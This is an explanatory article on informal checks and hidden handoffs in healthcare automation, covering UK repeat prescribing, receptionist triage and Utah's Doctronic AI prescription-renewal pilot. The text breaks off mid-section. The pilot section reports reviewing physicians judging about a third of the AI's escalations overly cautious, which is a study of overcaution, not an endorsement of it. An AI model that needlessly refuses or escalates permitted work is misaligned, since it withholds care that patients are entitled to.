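# Hidden handoffs when healthcare automates tasks that were never fully mapped

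## What informal checks and handoffs are

Healthcare relies in part on small human checks that appear in no procedure. In a hypothetical example, a clerk who processes requests for repeat medicines at a general practice notices that a patient with asthma wants a new inhaler two weeks early. The clerk knows from experience that an early request often means only a holiday or a lost inhaler, but can also mean that the asthma is getting worse, so the clerk tells the practice nurse. The nurse phones the patient and learns that they have been waking at night short of breath and using the inhaler far more than usual. The clerk's job description covers entering the request, but no document at the practice covers checking the date or telling the nurse.

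Suppose the practice now installs software that approves repeat requests. If the medicine is on the patient's list, the software sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. This is faster than having the clerk do it, but the clerk no longer looks at the date. Nobody decided to remove that check, because the people who chose the software didn't know about it. The nurse still assumes that someone at the front desk will speak up if a request looks odd.

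### The terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as entering a prescription request. A *process* is the series of tasks that takes a case from start to finish, in this example from the patient's request for an inhaler to the patient receiving it. In a *handoff*, one person or system passes a patient, information or a responsibility to another. This happens when one shift of nurses relieves another, and also when a clerk leans through a doorway and mentions an inhaler.

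An *informal check* is a human act that catches or corrects errors but appears in no procedure, job description or software specification. A documented check, by contrast, might be a rule that a second nurse must verify and sign for a high-risk drug. The rule specifies who must check and what they must look at, the signature leaves a record, and a missing signature is a warning. Anyone who automates the task can read the rule and decide what should replace it, but they would find no written description of the clerk's look at the date. A documented check can also have informal ones inside it. The second nurse signs for the drug and the dose, but may also notice that the patient in the bed looks much lighter than the weight on the chart.

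Informal checks also differ from workarounds because they add to a procedure rather than depart from it, although the same people often do both. Sheaff, Morando and colleagues (2020), in *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems*, describe workarounds as ways workers informally bypass or alter a formal process to achieve its purpose by other means. Huang (2021), in *Caring for Computers*, describes one at a 1,700-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan. When the computers crashed, the pharmacy could not dispense without an electronic prescription, so nurses took doctors' orders verbally and borrowed the drugs from other patients' supplies. Three of the five groups of nurses Huang interviewed described accepting spoken orders this way.

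A *hidden handoff* is one that nobody designed and that at least one party doesn't know about. Nobody designed the clerk's word to the nurse either, but it wasn't hidden because both of them knew about it. The software created a hidden handoff by shifting responsibility for spotting an early request from the clerk to whoever could still see the dates, perhaps a pharmacist or the patient, neither of whom was told. Sometimes nobody is left who could notice an early request, and the check disappears.

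A *process map* is a diagram of a task's steps, decisions, people, information and handoffs, in order. A map drawn from the practice's written procedures would show the clerk entering the request and an arrow to the person who approves it, but no arrow from the clerk to the nurse. A map can include informal checks, but only after someone has found them.

### Work as imagined and work as done

"Hidden handoff" is a working term with no research literature of its own. Its ideas come from ergonomics (the study of how people and their working conditions fit together) and the sociology of work.

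Ergonomics researchers distinguish between two versions of any job. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, defines *work as imagined* as the assumptions, stated or unstated, that people hold about how work should go. *Work as done* is how people actually do it, in a particular case or as a routine. Hollnagel traces the distinction to a 1955 French book by Ombredane and Faverge.

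The gap between the two versions does little harm when people imagine their own work. A nurse who finds a patient away at a scan, for example, changes the plan for the morning. Hollnagel is more concerned with people who imagine work that others will do at another time and place. People who write plans and procedures typically do so away from the workplace, without current knowledge of what happens there, and have little chance to learn that they were wrong. A manager who chooses software for someone else to use is in the same position.

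Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, apply the distinction between work as imagined and work as done to healthcare. They argue that nobody can specify clinical work completely, because conditions vary too much and the system is likely to change before anyone has finished describing it. In their view, staff therefore adjust what they do constantly, and care usually goes right because of these adjustments. The white paper argues this from principles and does not measure how much of healthcare's safety comes from adjustment. They also accept that the adjustments that produce good outcomes produce bad ones too. A clerk who queries early inhaler requests may catch worsening asthma one week, and the next week delay an inhaler that somebody needs that night. Work as done is therefore not always better than work as imagined, and Hollnagel and Clay-Williams recommend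 the two concepts partly because people can use them to compare the two without judging which is right.

The white paper also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The inhaler case is somewhat worse, because Bainbridge's designer at least knows about the leftover tasks and a person still does them. The people who chose the practice's software never noticed that someone was looking at the date, so they did not assign that check to anyone.

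### Articulation work

Ergonomics explains why a designer might miss the clerk's contribution. The American sociologist Anselm Strauss, who spent years studying hospitals, better describes the contribution itself. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) uses *articulation work* to mean the specifics of fitting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that the work keeps flowing. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* defines it more briefly as the work that gets things "back on track" when something unexpected happens.

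One of Strauss's examples is a simple nursing task. Patients easily develop chest infections after some kinds of surgery, so nurses get them to breathe deeply and cough up phlegm at regular intervals. These exercises hurt, so the nurse has to schedule them around pain relief, when the pain is not at its worst. The nurse also has to explain them before the operation, because afterwards the patient may be too heavily medicated to take anything in. If the nurse doesn't explain them, because the surgery was an emergency or the nurse was busy, the patient may later refuse to cough. An instruction to do breathing exercises would leave out almost all of this timing and explanation.

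Strauss distinguishes explicit articulation work, done by people whose assigned job is to coordinate, from implicit articulation work, such as that of secretaries on research projects, whom colleagues regard as invaluable but seldom credit. He adds that when routine work goes to plan, the people involved may feel that it coordinates itself and be unable to say how.

Some articulation work consists of catching errors, which is where it overlaps with informal checks. *Institutionalising emergent organisation in health and social care* (Allen, 2019) draws on a study that shadowed 40 hospital nurses in Wales. In one observation, a nurse has earlier advice from a doctor about a patient's dextrose infusion (a sugar solution given into a vein) and about monitoring the patient's blood glucose. Another team then decides that the patient can eat and drink, so the nurse phones a doctor to ask whether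 the advice still stands. Each decision could be sensible by itself but cause trouble in combination with the other, and the nurse was in a position to see that. In another observation, a ward has run out of an intravenous drug with a bank holiday weekend coming. The ward coordinator has decided not to page the pharmacist about it, but mentions it when they bump into each other as the coordinator heads to a coffee break.

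Observations like these show that such checks exist and what they look like. They cannot show how often a phone call of this sort prevents harm or how often it only confirms that all was well, and nobody knows those rates. Articulation work is also a broader category than these checks. It includes scheduling, finding equipment and, in Strauss's earlier work with colleagues, even formal routines and standards, most of which have nothing to do with catching mistakes.

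### Invisible work

Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible, because people always see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and the indicators change with the setting. At the invented practice, the manager's indicator might be the number of requests that the clerk enters in a day. The conversation about the inhaler doesn't add to that number, and reduces it if the conversation takes long enough.

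Workers can be visible while their work goes unnoticed. The podcast Talking About Organizations, summarising Star and Strauss, lists this as one of several forms of invisibility, along with the reverse, in which people see the product but not the employee. Receptionists fit the first description well, because everyone who enters a surgery sees them answering the phone but doesn't notice when they are also checking prescriptions.

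Some of this work may be better left hidden. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Star and Strauss's paper, treats visibility as neither good nor bad in itself and warns that revealing people's expertise can have drawbacks. A manager who learns that clerks have been forming views about patients' asthma may tell them to stop.

### Why informal checks leave no record

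Most informal checks take seconds and usually turn up nothing. The clerk glances at the date on every request but speaks to the nurse only when a date looks wrong. If that happens once in a five-day week, an analyst who sits beside the clerk for a full day has about a one in five chance of seeing it. On the other days, the analyst would see the clerk typing and record only that. Asking the clerk helps, but not reliably. *A Web on the Wind* notes that people are not always aware of their own expertise and how it functions.

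Status also matters. Clerks, receptionists, technicians and junior nurses are often the people in a position to notice an odd request, but they usually don't write the procedures. Staff without clinical authority also have a reason to raise a doubt in conversation rather than in writing, where it might look like a clinical judgement.

The benefit of a successful informal check is also hard to see. If the nurse phones in time, the patient does not end up in an emergency department, and no document records the avoided admission. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a precaution was the reason an accident did not happen. They add that when an organisation spends nothing on safety and no accident follows, the decision looks like a justified saving. Taking the clerk off prescription requests would look like a justified saving too, possibly for years.

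Jabin (2026), in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, argues that most hospital systems for reporting safety problems assume a discrete event, an identifiable error and observable harm. A check that worked leaves no harm to observe. Jabin adds that when staff compensate for a weak system, they also conceal its weakness, and managers take the absence of incidents as proof that the system is sound. The article is conceptual and does not estimate how much goes unreported, which would be hard to measure for the same reasons. Its account fits Strauss's observation that the coordination of routine work becomes visible mainly when something disrupts it. Automating a task is one such disruption, and an organisation may first learn that a check existed when removing it leads to harm.

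### Which kinds of automation matter here

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a person used to do. In healthcare, the term covers several quite different technologies, which affect informal checks in different ways.

The simplest form of automation is a fixed rule, such as approving the request if the last inhaler was issued at least a set number of days ago. A rule like this could replace the clerk's date check very well, since a program compares every date and is not affected by fatigue. But whoever writes the rule must know that the comparison matters, and someone must decide what happens to early requests. Systems commonly put cases they cannot process in an *exception queue*, a list that a person must then clear.

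Robots move and pack physical things, mainly medicines. When a pharmacy uses a robot, a technician may no longer hold the packet and notice that it is far too full. Record software handles communication. An *electronic health record* is software that holds patients' records and usually carries orders between departments. An *order entry system* is software in which clinicians enter orders for drugs, tests and referrals, instead of writing them on paper or giving them aloud. Such software may remove the phone calls and paper slips that people used to raise doubts, even when the same person still makes each clinical decision.

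Predictive models use patterns in past data to estimate how likely something is, for instance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or that a breast X-ray shows a cancer. They produce a score or an alert, and somebody has to act on it. Language-model agents, the newest kind, run on the same sort of model as a chatbot and can hold a conversation with a patient, then take actions such as booking an appointment. Such an agent might well pick out the early inhaler request without a rule for it, if it has access to the earlier dates. It would then have to refer the case to a human, a step known as *escalation*, and the referral helps only if it reaches someone who knows they are now responsible for such cases.

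## Repeat prescriptions: receptionists' unrecorded checks and automated renewal

The clerk who noticed the early inhaler request is invented, but managing repeat prescriptions is a core part of a receptionist's job in UK general practice, and the UK requires no training for it. A repeat prescription is one that the practice issues without a consultation between clinician and patient. Litchfield, Gale and colleagues (2016) report in *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies* that repeats account for three quarters of all drugs UK clinicians prescribe, and that half of all patients get treatment this way.

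### What receptionists add

Much of what researchers know about this work comes from observation. In 2011, Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues published an ethnography, a study based on long periods observing people in their ordinary surroundings, of repeat prescribing in UK general practice in the *BMJ*. Litchfield and colleagues, summarising this and related research, describe repeat prescribing as a complex routine that needs both clinical and administrative staff. Receptionists use tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and which they might struggle to put into words, to adapt the official routine to each request. They make hidden contributions to safety, and there is evidence that they consider themselves accountable to patients for these contributions.

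That sense of accountability is easy to lose in automation, because it isn't in the job description either. A receptionist who feels answerable to a patient has a reason to chase a doubtful request even when no rule requires it. This discretion can also work against patients. Litchfield and colleagues cite research in which receptionists judged patients on appearance, accent and ethnicity, which could affect patients' access. A check that depends on knowing the patient probably protects familiar patients best.

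These checks also leave errors in place, so an automated system would be replacing a fallible process. Litchfield and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.9% of repeat prescriptions contain an error. They don't define an error or say how serious these were, and the figure doesn't show how many more there would have been without receptionists.

Very little of this kind of work is written down. For *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* (Grant, Checkland and colleagues, 2017), Suzanne Grant spent 1,787 hours observing eight general practices in Scotland and England between 2011 and 2014. The fieldwork covered repeat prescribing, but the paper deals with test results, another high-volume job that starts with reception staff. All eight practices described the official steps in much the same way, but five had no written protocol. The other three had brief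 technical instructions, such as how to use the document software, and staff rarely looked at them.

Actual practice varied a good deal. When it was unclear who had ordered a test, the receptionist in most practices chose a clinician, weighing how quickly each GP dealt with results against a fair division of the work. Three practices gave the scanning of paper results to one senior receptionist, and a colleague at one of them said this person "knows the job and the patients well". Larger practices, which handled 80 to 100 results a day, numbered each paper result and entered it in a log book so none went missing. Smaller practices, with about 30 a day, didn't think this was necessary.

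Staff may also disagree about whether a check is worth the effort. At one practice, the nurses filed normal results themselves and passed only abnormal ones to the GPs. A new part-time GP objected that a normal result can also require action, such as further tests, and asked to see every result for the tests she had ordered. The partners criticised this as "overly attentive". Software that filed normal results automatically would put the partners' view into practice, and whoever installed it might never learn that anyone had disagreed.

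### Checks at the pharmacy

The prescription then goes from the practice to a pharmacy. For *‘It's all about patient safety’*, Fudge and Swinglehurst (2021) spent 140 hours observing four community pharmacies in England and interviewed 21 staff there. One pharmacy, which they call Willow, had a robot that filled dosette boxes (trays that sort a patient's tablets by day and time).

Staff said repeatedly that the pharmacy had the robot for patient safety, but it also gave them new tasks and checks. They had to remove tablets from their packaging, label them and pour them into the right one of 400 containers. They also had to remember which drugs ran low fastest, because the robot's suction arm could not reach the tablets in an underfilled container. Tablets sometimes jumped from one compartment to the next, so staff counted the tablets in each compartment afterwards. At a sister pharmacy that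 received boxes from the robot, pharmacists tipped each box and flicked it from underneath to count the tablets inside.

More than two years after the robot arrived, Willow's manager was still writing its procedure, and explained that the staff usually knew the best way. Automation at Willow therefore created informal checks, which went unrecorded like the older ones. If the owners later cut staff because a robot now fills the boxes, these checks could be lost too.

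Staff at the pharmacies worked hard to dispense exactly what the prescriber had ordered, and the pharmacist's clinical check corrected errors in individual drugs. However, they did not challenge the total number of drugs a patient was taking, even when it might be dangerously high, because they saw that as the prescriber's responsibility. This division of labour depends on a prescriber considering the whole patient.

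### How Utah's automated renewal works

Utah has begun to test software that takes over much of the prescriber's part in renewals. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced what it described as the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. Doctronic offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules while the company tests its product under supervision.

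The steps appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties had signed it in October 2025. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture. It then checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a US network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled.

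Next, the AI takes a medical history. It confirms the drug, the dose, how often the patient takes it and by what route. It asks what condition the drug is for and whether it is working, then checks for side effects and for interactions with the patient's other medicines and supplements. It also asks about allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

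About 190 drugs are eligible, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Albuterol, the asthma reliever called salbutamol in Britain, is also eligible, so the automated renewal system could well receive an early request for an inhaler.

The system must escalate a case to a physician licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. But if the software cannot identify the patient, match the name on the label or read the prescription, it tells the patient that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. Blurred photographs may cause most of these failures, but a name that doesn't match could also mean that someone has been taking a relative's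 tablets, and technical support is poorly placed to discover that.

Pharmacists can still intervene. Doctronic must mark each renewal as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist with a concern can refer it to a Doctronic physician through a direct channel. This handoff was designed, and the pharmacist knows about it. But the agreement does not require Doctronic to send the patient's answers with the prescription, so the pharmacist may know that an AI approved the drug without knowing what the patient told it. There may also be a named prescriber who has never had contact with the patient. The state agreed not to take action against providers who rely on the AI in this way.

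Physician review loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Two press accounts of these phases differ from the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement sets a much smaller test of 250 patients for the whole pilot. With about 190 drugs on the list, that averages little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several. While common drugs will get many reviews before phase two begins, rare ones may get none. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company will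 sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every request. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information. When it escalated, the physician agreed 69% of the time and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

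Some reports put agreement at 97% instead of 91%. Both figures are correct, but 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians thought appropriate. Fierce Healthcare explains that the second physician looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information.

Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician agreed with about 65 of those and hesitated over six or seven. The second physician would have renewed about four of the doubtful ones, which leaves roughly two that neither physician supported. The AI escalated the other 28 requests, and physicians thought about 19 of those escalations were right and nine were unnecessary.

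The 91% is the better figure because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 65 approvals, they would presumably have questioned some of them. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is reasonable evidence that the AI reads a case file about as well as a physician does.

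The agreement rate is weaker evidence that the file contains what it should. Reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. They could spot some gaps, and they asked for more information in 9% of cases. But if a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and nothing in the answers hinted at it, the AI and the physician would both miss it and still agree. The clerk in the inhaler example noticed the date of the request, which did not depend on what the patient chose to mention. A high agreement rate cannot show whether checks like that have been lost.

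The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. An earlier report at about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, had described no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its system and physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of incidents is mildly reassuring, but a patient's asthma might slowly worsen through several easy renewals without ever being recorded as an incident, for the reasons Jabin gives about hospital reporting systems.

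Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The Office said in the data sheet that less overcaution would eventually improve access, but that it was in no hurry. Each escalation gives a physician a chance to notice something that wasn't on the AI's list, so cutting those that reviewers judged unnecessary will also cut an unknown number of chance discoveries.

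### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without reassessment, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

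The next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the pilot included many of the safeguards they suggested. It also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on later proposals. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board's chair urging the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

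Doctronic and the board were describing different tasks. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic calls renewals repetitive administrative work and observes that clinicians often approve them without clinical contact with the patient. The board describes a fresh clinical assessment each time. In Hollnagel's terms, both descriptions may be work as imagined. The Office later described something in between, where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at recent tests, but it conceded that precise national data are lacking.

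If that is how renewals usually happen, many already fall short of the board's standard, and the AI's questions may be more thorough than what patients get now. Doctronic's proposal describes the call a pharmacist has to make to the prescriber's office when a prescription has expired as a burden on pharmacists and a delay for patients. It is both, but the proposal leaves out that the call may also be how a practice finds out that a patient has run out early, or has been getting a drug that the doctor meant to stop.

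The state refused to suspend the pilot because physicians review each prescription before it is renewed, but this review is also temporary. It is required only in phase one, and the pilot is meant to test whether the state can safely end it.

### Whether renewal should require the patient's record

The board's letter left open the narrower question of how much of a patient's history the AI should have to see. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should need access to the electronic health record that a patient's usual provider keeps.

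In the memorandum, the Office calls Surescripts "a fill record" and the full record "a clinical narrative". A fill record does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. It may not show that a patient has developed kidney disease, become pregnant or been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The bipolar diagnosis matters if the patient takes a common type of antidepressant. A prescription may also still look active after a specialist stopped the drug at a recent visit.

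It then argues that much ordinary prescribing also happens without the full record. Emergency doctors often work without one. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug based on the pharmacy's own file, and telehealth companies have for years renewed prescriptions for patients they don't know. Requiring the full record would hold the AI to a standard that several human services don't meet.

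The Office also points out the main weakness in that comparison, which is that those other settings make up for the missing record in ways that a text conversation with an AI does not. An emergency doctor can examine the patient. A local pharmacist knows what the pharmacy has dispensed before and, according to the memorandum, may remember the patient, an informal check that policy documents rarely mention. The Office also accepts that missing history generally matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's whole subject.

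The Office considered three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or after a free video appointment. Under Option B, it would have to recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but patients could decline and give a reason. Option C would change nothing. The Office chose B. It judged that A would add only a little safety, that B would give the AI about as much information as several existing renewal methods rely on, and that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risk. It had also warned that A would restrict access for some patients, including those with no usual provider, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. Elsewhere it cited an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, so making renewal harder also carries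 risks. The pilot had not yet shown that it helps patients take their medicines as prescribed.

The case for B over A depends heavily on the Office's claim that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, the Office mentions kidney function as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill. The Office's other reason for thinking that A would add little is that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but this reason will no longer apply when phase one ends.

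The proposals for individual drugs are probably the more useful part. The Office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and other signs of bleeding, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These rules would make the system always ask questions that an alert clinician might happen to ask.

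The state's later slides list better record access, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide, among the pilot's enhancements. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the Office had set up a joint working group with the board.

Around August 2026, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. That could mean fewer than 250 patients had used it, or that the state wasn't yet satisfied with the results. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension from the state to continue past late October.

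Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Utah has gone beyond renewals by letting another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

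### Which checks the automated path keeps

The table below compares the checks around a repeat prescription in a staffed practice or pharmacy with the steps in Doctronic's agreement.

| Check | Staffed practice or pharmacy | Doctronic pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right patient and drug | Staff may know the patient, or ask for a name and address | Identity service, photograph of the label, Surescripts | Replaced, probably by something stricter |
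| Change of dose | Staff can see the practice's own record | A newer prescription in Surescripts goes to a physician | Partly replaced; misses changes that produced no new prescription |
| Early request | A clerk may notice the date | Surescripts holds the fill history, but no listed step looks for early requests | Unclear |
| Side effects and interactions | Depends on whether a clinician looks or asks | The AI asks every patient | Probably stronger |
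| Who handles a doubtful case | A receptionist may choose a clinician who knows the patient | Set triggers send it to a Doctronic physician | Replaced, without the familiarity |
| Whether the patient's own practice hears of the request | The request arrives there | No listed step informs the practice | Dropped |
| Check before dispensing | A pharmacist's clinical check | The same, with a label showing that an AI approved the renewal | Kept |

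The two middle columns rest on different kinds of evidence. Observers documented that British reception staff know patients and choose clinicians for them, though Grant and colleagues saw this when staff were handling test results. The claims that a clerk will notice an early request or spot a changed dose in the practice's record are inferences from what receptionists can see. The Doctronic column comes from a contract, so it describes how the work is supposed to be done. To find out how the pilot works in practice, someone would need to sit with Doctronic's physicians and the pharmacists who receive its renewals, as Grant did with staff in general practices.

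The two countries also organise care differently. A British practice usually holds the patient's record and issues the repeat itself, so its receptionist, nurse and doctor can all see the same request. Americans may get care from several unconnected providers, and the British studies cannot show what problems staff in Utah clinics were catching before January 2026. Utah adults with no usual provider have no receptionist checking their requests, so the automated path may give them more checks than they had.

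For a patient who does have a regular practice, the outcome of the early inhaler request depends on what the patient tells the AI. If the patient reports waking at night short of breath, that should trigger an escalation. The AI asks about symptoms every time, whereas the clerk asks only if the date looks wrong, so the pilot is probably safer than the front desk in this case.

If the patient is in a hurry and answers that everything is fine, staff at the practice would still see from the date that the request was early and have reason to doubt the answer. In the pilot, the system would catch this only if somebody had programmed it to compare the dates, and the nurse who knows the patient would not hear about the request. An insurer might refuse to pay for an early refill, but that would control costs without prompting anyone to ask about the patient's breathing. The pharmacist would be best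 placed to notice. Under the agreement, pharmacists get a label and a physician to contact, but no warning that they may now be the only people looking at the dates.

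## Patient intake: from reception desks to online forms and voice agents

When a patient contacts a GP practice about a new problem, the first person to judge how serious it sounds is often a receptionist with no clinical qualification. Burrows, Gale and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the clinically orientated roles of the general practice receptionist*, cite a 2013 survey in which 18% of GP practices said that reception staff had some involvement in telephone triage, the sorting of callers by urgency. The survey did not define involvement, and the true share is probably much higher, since any receptionist who chooses between offering an appointment today and one next week is sorting callers by urgency.

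### The steps of a first contact

Whoever takes the call has to identify the caller, hear the problem, judge its urgency, decide where the patient should go and make sure they get there. At each step, staff can learn more than the caller means to tell them.

Staff officially identify a caller by name and perhaps date of birth, but they also know their regular callers. Litchfield, Gale and colleagues (2023), in *You're only a receptionist, what do you want to know for?*, analysed interviews with 19 receptionists at five practices in the English West Midlands. One described patients who ring and talk for a long time because they have no family, and said that staff would get a doctor to phone them if they were stuck. A receptionist may also wonder why a daughter is ringing for a father who normally rings for himself.

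The next step is to hear the problem. Another receptionist explained that callers with chest pain sometimes turn out to have a chest infection, so staff ask about other symptoms before telling anyone to call an ambulance. On the phone, staff can also hear signs the caller may not mention, such as breathlessness, muddled answers or a frightened relative in the background. In cancer care, nurses take many of these calls, and ONS Voice, a publication for oncology nurses, lists recognising underlying issues among the skills they need.

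Staff sometimes have to set a rule aside when they judge a case to be urgent. One practice asked patients to ring before five o'clock. A woman rang at ten to six to say her leg was blue and had swollen to twice its size, which can be a sign of a dangerous blood clot. The receptionist could have told her to call back in the morning, but went to find the doctor, who saw her within 20 minutes. The interview does not include the diagnosis, so the effect of waiting overnight is unknown.

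Receptionists use local knowledge to decide where to send each patient. One receptionist said they had learned over years in the job to send a child with a rash to a doctor, because the nurses at their practice don't see children.

Confirming what will happen next is probably the easiest step to skip. *Patient satisfaction tied to helpful receptionist in GP practices* (Management in Practice, 2016) describes a study of recorded calls in which less effective receptionists hung up without doing this. They also offered no alternative when they could not meet a patient's first request. Patients were less satisfied at practices where receptionists handled calls this way, but the study did not measure whether they came to harm.

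### How well receptionists recognise a stroke

The best evidence on receptionists' judgement comes from an experiment reported in *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of Patients with Stroke (RECEPTS)* (Mellor, Sheppard and colleagues, 2015). Five trained role players phoned 52 general practices in the Birmingham area, making ten calls to each. Receptionists knew a study was under way, but not that it concerned stroke. The caller was the patient in five of the ten scripts and the patient's adult child in the other five. The right response was to tell the caller to ring for an ambulance or to put them straight through to a GP, because clot-dissolving drugs work only if patients get them quickly.

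Receptionists did one or the other in 69% of the 520 calls. In the rest, their responses included offering an appointment for later that day or the next and advising the patient to go to an emergency department. Mellor and colleagues counted advising an emergency department visit as a delay, partly because patients who don't grasp the urgency may put off the journey.

Receptionists' responses varied greatly with what the caller said. The best-known signs of stroke are a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. The odds of an immediate response were about a third as high when the caller described one or two of these signs as when the caller described all three, and only 3% as high when the caller described none. The caller who described none reported vomiting, fever and double vision, and vomiting and double vision can come from a stroke at the back of the brain. Another caller reported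 much the same symptoms but added that they thought they were having a stroke, and 48 of the 52 receptionists who took that call responded immediately.

Everyday performance may be worse than 69%. According to Mellor and colleagues, only 3% of people who phone the emergency services with an acute stroke mention more than one symptom, so real calls resemble the harder scripts. The result may also be high because the practices had volunteered and the role players avoided the busiest times of day. But involving a doctor does not guarantee a better result. Earlier studies found that only 55–71% of stroke patients who contacted their GP first were correctly sent on to the emergency services.

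Some of these failures look fixable. Of the 183 receptionists who returned a questionnaire, 73% could name all three well-known signs of stroke, but only four named vomiting, and just 14% had received any stroke training. A list of questions would help, and software can reliably ask every question on it.

The experiment did not test whether receptionists notice what a caller leaves unsaid. In every script with a speech problem, the adult child described it. None of the role players posing as patients had a speech problem, so no receptionist had a chance to hear slurred speech and act on it. The role players also kept the same tone each time they performed a script, which made the comparison between practices fairer but meant the experiment could not measure the effect of a frightened voice.

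### Discretion and unfair gatekeeping

Litchfield and colleagues describe receptionists as "street-level bureaucrats", a term for front-line public workers whose individual decisions shape how a policy works in practice. The receptionists talked about "common sense". One used it to decide that a patient who needed a contraceptive injection could wait until the next day. The researchers point out that common sense draws on personal experience, so it can include wrong assumptions and prejudice.

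These assumptions matter more when appointments are scarce. One practice released five or six emergency appointments at half past two each afternoon, first come, first served, and a receptionist there said that staff could sometimes have filled twenty. Some patients exaggerate their symptoms to get one. Interviewees suggested that they were more likely to accommodate people who understood and followed the system. Patients who are confused or speak little English will find that harder, though they may be just as ill.

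All 19 interviewees were white women. Litchfield and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity at the front desk could put off some patients, including men and people from ethnic minorities, but note that nobody has directly studied how receptionists' backgrounds affect their decisions. Interviews can also miss mistakes, because receptionists remember cases like the blue leg but may never learn about a caller they wrongly told to wait.

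### What online forms change

Practices in England must now offer patients an online consultation tool. The patient types a request, and staff read and sort it later. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) looked into these tools after patients and staff raised concerns.

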